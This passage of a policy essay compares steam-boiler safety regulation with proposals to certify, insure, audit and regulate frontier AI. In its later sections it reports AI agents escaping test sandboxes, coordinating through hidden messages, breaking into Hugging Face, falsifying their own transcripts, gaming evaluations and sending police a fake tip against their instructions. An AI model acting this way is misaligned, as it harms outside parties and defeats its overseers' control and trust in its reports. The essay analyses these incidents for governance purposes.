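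Manufacturers that sold across the country now faced the prospect of different rules in every state. ASME began work on a common code in 1911 and published it in 1915 as the 1914 edition, a book of 114 small pages. Some manufacturers opposed its limits on steam pressure, and railway managers wanted separate rules for their locomotives. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

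ASME's code became binding only where a government adopted it. By ASME's count, 49 of the 50 states and all the Canadian provinces have now adopted at least part of it. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code outstanding, but gives no explosion rate to compare with those of the 1880s.

The code also depended on inspectors whom every state would trust. In 1919 the chief inspectors of several states and cities formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. The board examines and commissions inspectors, who work for governments or insurance companies. One of these inspectors must approve a new boiler before the maker can stamp it as meeting the code, and a state can then accept a boiler built elsewhere without repeating the inspection.

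Missouri law requires regular inspection of high-pressure boilers by the state or an insurer, but it exempted the city of St. Louis, which instead required a licensed engineer on site whenever such a boiler was running. In April 2017 a steam vessel the size of a van burst at the city's Loy-Lange Box Company, flew into the air and landed in the offices of a neighbouring business. Claims Journal's *Experts Question Missouri City's Boiler Standards After Blast*, written within days, reported three deaths, and a fourth victim died later. Federal investigators found that corrosion had thinned the bottom of the vessel. Staff had noticed a leak the week before, but the company restarted the system before the repair.

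The city had argued that its licensed engineers amounted to constant inspection. Loy-Lange employed three, one of whom died in the explosion. David Douin, then head of the National Board, replied that an engineer cannot be objective about his own employer's boiler, because the boss may want to finish a production run before fixing it. Elsewhere in Missouri, the state issued more than 20,000 certificates a year for boilers and pressure vessels, and typically found about 2,000 in dangerous condition.

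Independent experts can have interests of their own, as the Supreme Court case *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) showed. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel, after a short delay, when the water ran low. A vice-president of its main competitor, McDonnell & Miller, sat on the ASME committee that interpreted the code's rules on fuel cutoffs. In 1971 he and the committee's chairman, who worked for Hartford, helped draft a letter asking ASME about such devices. The chairman then prepared ASME's answer, which McDonnell & Miller used to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. The court held ASME liable under antitrust law, even though the men were volunteers, because they had acted with the society's apparent authority.

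### From Brockton to AI

Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, cite the Grover disaster to argue that governments should regulate AI and robots before more people die. They write that companies had called steam machinery too complex for hurried rules, and that its dangers seemed mysterious until ASME demanded risk analysis. But the Franklin Institute had explained the main causes of explosions by 1836. An independent inspector had also passed the Grover boiler twelve weeks before it burst, so the disaster is better evidence for design standards than for inspection alone.

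Davi Ottenheimer made a more specific proposal in August 2026 in *No Brakes, No Speed*, a post on his blog, flyingpenguin. He wants to ban running any AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, without an independent certificate that its containment and monitoring work. Each system would need its own certificate, which would have to be renewed.

Ottenheimer says this would speed up the adoption of AI. He points to recent incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. He says cautious customers now check agents themselves before using them, and that one trusted certificate could replace many of these checks. The argument is plausible, and the National Board spared states the same kind of repeated work.

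His history is weaker, because he writes that steam power "scaled" after the ASME code, when the country already had about 100,000 boilers by 1890. France had strict rules early and far fewer steam engines than Britain, although Fressoz attributes the difference mainly to expensive coal and slower industrialisation. The French rules may even have helped Julien Belleville's boiler, which sold well abroad. It heated water in narrow tubes, which avoided the thick walls that their formula required for a large cylinder. The boiler record suggests that safety rules need not hold a technology back, but it does not suggest that they speed it up.

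Ottenheimer also says that Hartford's inspected boilers failed at a fraction of the usual rate, though he gives no figures. Fressoz's less favourable view of Hartford is compatible with this, because the company could have protected its own customers while most American boilers went uninspected. If so, voluntary inspection reached too few boilers, which strengthens Ottenheimer's case for making certificates compulsory.

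### Who can refuse an AI system

In March 2026 Hartford, which now calls itself HSB, announced insurance for small and medium-sized businesses whose use of AI leads to lawsuits over injuries, property damage or advertising. In one of its examples, an employee of an appliance shop uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, and the instructions lead to a leak and serious water damage. Other insurers will add the coverage to their own policies once regulators approve it. HSB says it fills gaps left by new AI exclusions in standard liability insurance.

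HSB does not describe any inspection of the customer's AI. In this respect, its policy is more like the insurance that British boiler owners bought for 3 shillings than the inspection they bought for 17. If an insurer declines to cover a business, the business can still use the AI.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers of AI agents also provide inspection. This would include audits, performance tests and deliberate attempts to make an agent misbehave, all repeated while the policy runs. Without such checks, the paper expects companies with weak safeguards to be the most eager to buy insurance, which would raise prices until careful companies stopped buying it. With boilers, the suspicion is instead that careful owners were the ones who bought insurance. Boiler insurers could also base much of the price on a boiler's size and age, whereas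 two AI agents that give financial advice may look alike but have very different safeguards.

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from older policies whose premiums did not account for the risk. They also note that American workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after the law required employers to carry insurance for their workers. That fits the British insurers' belief that insurance depends on firm legal liability.

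Several of these authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the plan. The company launched its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. An outside auditor checks the customer's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent fail. The auditor can refuse a certificate, so AIUC-1 has a real inspector, but no law requires an agent to be certified. A company that both writes a standard and arranges insurance around it needs safeguards against conflicts of interest like those in the Hydrolevel case.

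Neither scheme is mainly concerned with the developers of frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check these developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The paper describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which the paper recommends that leading developers reach soon, relies less on the company's own statements. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

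Outsiders now usually get confidential access through private contracts, and the developer can influence what they examine, when they do it and what they publish. An auditor who depends on the developer's fees also has the same reason to be lenient as the steamboat inspectors of 1838, who lived on fees from the owners. Brundage and colleagues want rules against shopping around for a favourable auditor, and a body that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. They would rely mainly on government purchasing rules and clearer insurance terms to get developers to take part. A developer that failed an audit might lose customers or insurance, but it could still release the model.

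## How far an AI system resembles a boiler

The most detailed comparison between steam boilers and computers predates the AI systems people now apply it to. Nancy Leveson, then a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argued in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992) that software engineers were repeating the mistakes of the steam age. She was writing about software in general, especially the programs that control reactors, aircraft and medical machines. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the paper in 2021.

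### What Leveson saw in the boilers

In Leveson's account, people used high-pressure steam before they understood it. James Watt ran his engines at 5 to 15 psi and campaigned against higher pressures as too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers, many of them untrained, were willing to take the risk. Knowledge of engines then grew much faster than knowledge of boilers. Leveson saw a similar imbalance in computing, where hardware was improving faster than the ability to write dependable software.

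This part of the comparison fits AI well. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that training may have contributed by rewarding the models for cheating at their tasks. OpenAI reached this view only after the incident, when it searched the training records for behaviour it now knew to look for.

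Leveson also argues that safety valves and fusible plugs failed because engineers added them without understanding why boilers exploded. The boiler record supports her on the plug, which failed for reasons nobody knew until the Franklin Institute's experiments. The valve is a weaker example, because it often failed when crews weighted it down to get more power. The OpenAI incident partly resembled both failures. The company had tested its sandboxes, the isolated computers meant to contain the models, but the models got out by combining software flaws that nobody had known about. To see what the models could do, OpenAI was also testing them with weaker safeguards than its customers get.

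Owners and crews took most of the blame for explosions, and critics rarely faulted the engineers who designed the machines. Leveson thinks people still blame operators too readily. She cites an Air Force study of 681 in-flight emergencies, in which crews recovered from equipment and maintenance faults 659 times and there were only 10 pilot errors.

AI fits this part less well, because developers have accepted some of the blame. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company pointed to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the tests connected to the internet. But Anthropic also examined its models' conduct. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos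 5 still attacked. The company called its models' actions misaligned, meaning contrary to what it had intended.

### Products with a single job

Leveson's remedy was to keep dangerous systems simple. She praised the shutdown software of a Canadian nuclear plant, which was short enough, at about 6,000 lines, for engineers to check with mathematical methods as well as ordinary tests. A British system of 100,000 lines was too complex to check this way. She also wanted physical safety devices as a backup. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left these out when they introduced computer control and added them only after a series of massive overdoses, some fatal, between 1985 and 1987.

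Inspection and certification should carry over fairly well from boilers to narrow AI products, such as a program that looks for tumours on scans. The program's job is fixed, so a hospital can test it on thousands of scans for which doctors already know the diagnosis. Its mistakes harm patients one at a time and happen often enough to count. A regulator can find out who sells it and which hospitals use it. The program resembles a boiler in all these respects.

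How people use the product still matters. Leveson describes an airline whose maintenance got worse after it introduced advisory software, because staff stopped making their own decisions. Quality recovered when the software gave information only on request.

Engineers cannot check a frontier model as the Canadians checked their shutdown software, because the model has no single purpose and nobody writes it line by line. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* notes that verifying even simple properties of such a network can be "NP-complete", meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

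People raise similar objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI has many uses, is hard to detect and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, because finding that a successful policy would not transfer is itself a lesson. Frontier models differ from boilers in five main ways, and each makes a different tool of boiler safety less effective for AI.

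### Testing without a gauge

Inspectors under the 1852 Act knew a boiler's maximum working pressure, and the hydrostatic test applied one and a half times that pressure. AI developers have evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, but they have no agreed unit for measuring danger and no agreed way to test a model beyond the demands of normal use. OpenAI also found models reasoning about how a test would score them, so a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

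Test results also depend heavily on the set-up. After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks the computers around it. The tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. A boiler's strength did not depend on who tested it, whereas either of the model's results could be the relevant one, depending on who runs it and how.

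The hydrostatic test was also fairly safe, because the boiler held only cold water. There is no obvious way to make an evaluation of how well a model can break into computers as safe. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 both happened during such evaluations.

These problems make inspection certificates, which American steamboat law had relied on since 1838, less useful for AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell consider whether governments could approve frontier models as they approve new drugs, and conclude that a simple version of this approach would suit AI poorly.

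In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose that developers write "safety cases", which aviation and nuclear power already use. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This helps with the 100-fold problem because the developer has to specify the setting. It does not supply the missing measurements, and a regulator would need considerable expertise to spot a bad argument. But boiler inspectors also began without good measurements, since American law did not require a measured strength on every plate until 1871.

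### Accidents that nobody hears

Engineers learned about boilers from hundreds of explosions, each of which did only local damage. Leveson warned that with some computer-controlled systems "even a few accidents may be disastrous". The worst fear about frontier models is a catastrophe that leaves no chance to correct the rules. Frazier's advice to try first and regulate later works only if the early harms are small enough to learn from.

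Some small accidents have already happened. In the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", the company had set AI agents to work on separate test problems. Without being told to, the agents found a way to leave messages for one another inside OpenAI's network, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of answers.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June also led staff to the message board, but that they decided not to stop the evaluation. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise what the messages meant. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Similarly,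 few people on the rivers had heard of the Franklin Institute's research.

Everyone nearby knew when a boiler had exploded, but an AI incident can go unnoticed even by the system's developer. Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to find the four models that had reached the open internet (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

In October 2026 Anthropic reported further cases. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reports that a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) adds that Claude models filed visa forms during tests.

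Regulators therefore depend on developers to look for incidents and report them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's definition of this term was written for products with a specific purpose. The definition covers deaths, serious injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If "property" means physical objects, the Hugging Face breach may not count. The European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, do count serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU, but it did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which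 tried to steal users' credentials.

California's SB 53 is narrower still. It defines four kinds of reportable incident, and three require physical harm to have already occurred, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to escape control, counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's government has asked for a wider definition. By October 2026 the White House was also requiring AI companies to report security incidents, as Slashdot notes.

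LawAI wants developers to report near misses and preserve the evidence for five years, and wants the state to have the power to investigate. A precedent in steamboat law is the sealed instrument of 1871, which recorded the highest steam pressure a crew had used. A trustworthy record may be harder to guarantee with AI, because some agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified transcripts of their own activity. Better reporting would show how models go wrong in minor incidents, but a catastrophe might not begin the same way.

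### Ten thousand copies

Boilers mostly failed one at a time, but every copy of an AI model has the same flaws. Different programs may also share flaws. Leveson describes aircraft systems in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program and the computer took the majority answer. This design assumed that the versions would fail independently, but experiments cast doubt on that assumption. AI agents can also pass on what they discover. LawAI reports that the Hugging Face incident involved roughly 1,200 agents, 700 of which joined the attack.

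Shared flaws are a serious problem for insurers. With 10,000 boilers, a British insurer of the 1860s collected £1,500 a year, enough to pay for two explosions at £750 each. Suppose all the boilers had the same hidden flaw, with a 2-in-10,000 chance each year of bursting them all. The average yearly loss would still be £1,500, but the insurer would pay nothing in almost every year and owe £7.5 million, or 5,000 years of premiums, in the year the boilers burst.

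In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) uses the example of nuclear power to argue that insurers can be useful even when losses are rare and enormous. Trout expects insurers to study the risks and encourage safer designs if the law makes liability clear and insurance compulsory. Governments would cover losses that no insurer could bear. Trout does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation.

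Identical copies can also make an AI model easier to correct and examine. When a developer runs a model on its own computers and customers use it over the internet, one correction reaches every copy, whereas owners of lap-joint boilers had to replace them one by one. A single examination can also cover every copy if they all run in the same set-up.

### Where an inspector can look

Boilers weighed tons, and steamboats had to call at ports where inspectors could reach them, but most American sawmill boilers still escaped supervision. AI models are even harder to find if their developers publish the weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy the model, alter it and run it in private. Withdrawing the model's certificate would not stop people from using those copies. OpenAI expects many models from other developers,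 including open-source ones, to match the abilities behind the July breach soon.

Downloadable models also help defenders. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own computers to counter the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as wanting "broad access to AI for every defender". He has a commercial interest in this view because Hugging Face hosts such models, but a ban on them could have deprived his company of a tool it needed.

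Inspectors can still examine a model before its developer publishes it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. Hatz describes proposals to control the supply of advanced chips, much as governments control nuclear material. Neither approach would recall weights that are already public.

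Regulating the developer would also cover models that never go on sale. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was for OpenAI's internal use only, so a licence to release a model would not have covered it. A licence to run a steamboat came early enough because the boilers did not endanger passengers until the boat ran. LawAI says it is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

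### Seventy-six years

The first ASME boiler code, published in the 1914 edition, came 76 years after the first federal steamboat safety law and took about four years to write and publish. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and had released at least two more leading models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, it would release about two dozen leading models in four years, though not every new version would be a new kind of system.

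Much of the 76 years had little to do with engineering. Congress took sixteen years after the Franklin Institute's report to pass an effective law, and explosions fell sharply within about a year. A determined government could have moved much faster, though probably not fast enough to keep up with AI models that change every few months.

Rules that contain fixed numbers are especially vulnerable to fast change. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a 2024 projection that training a model with 10^26 operations, the computing threshold in California's SB 1047, would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would drop below the bill's $100 million threshold after about 16 months, and the bill would no longer cover such a model.

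Outdated rules can also be too strict. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had steam engines of up to fourteen tons in mind, but the limit also applied to the light motor cars of the 1890s until a new law raised it in 1896. Lindsey reports the common view that these laws caused Britain to lose its lead in motor cars, but does not try to prove it.

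One remedy is to let a regulator update the details, as Congress did for steamboats in 1871. LawAI wants California's emergency services office to be able to add new kinds of reportable incident without waiting for the legislature. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, also of LawAI, want governments to build expertise, sources of information and legal powers now, and avoid heavy rules until they know more.

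Another LawAI proposal ties the start of a regulation to progress in AI. A law restricting the export of risky models, for example, would take effect a month after an official found that an automated tool could identify the models it covers. The tool would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% and could cost no more than $10,000 per model. This would keep compliance cheap, and lawmakers would not have to guess the right date years ahead. But LawAI admits that the current draft would let a government opposed to regulation delay the finding for years.
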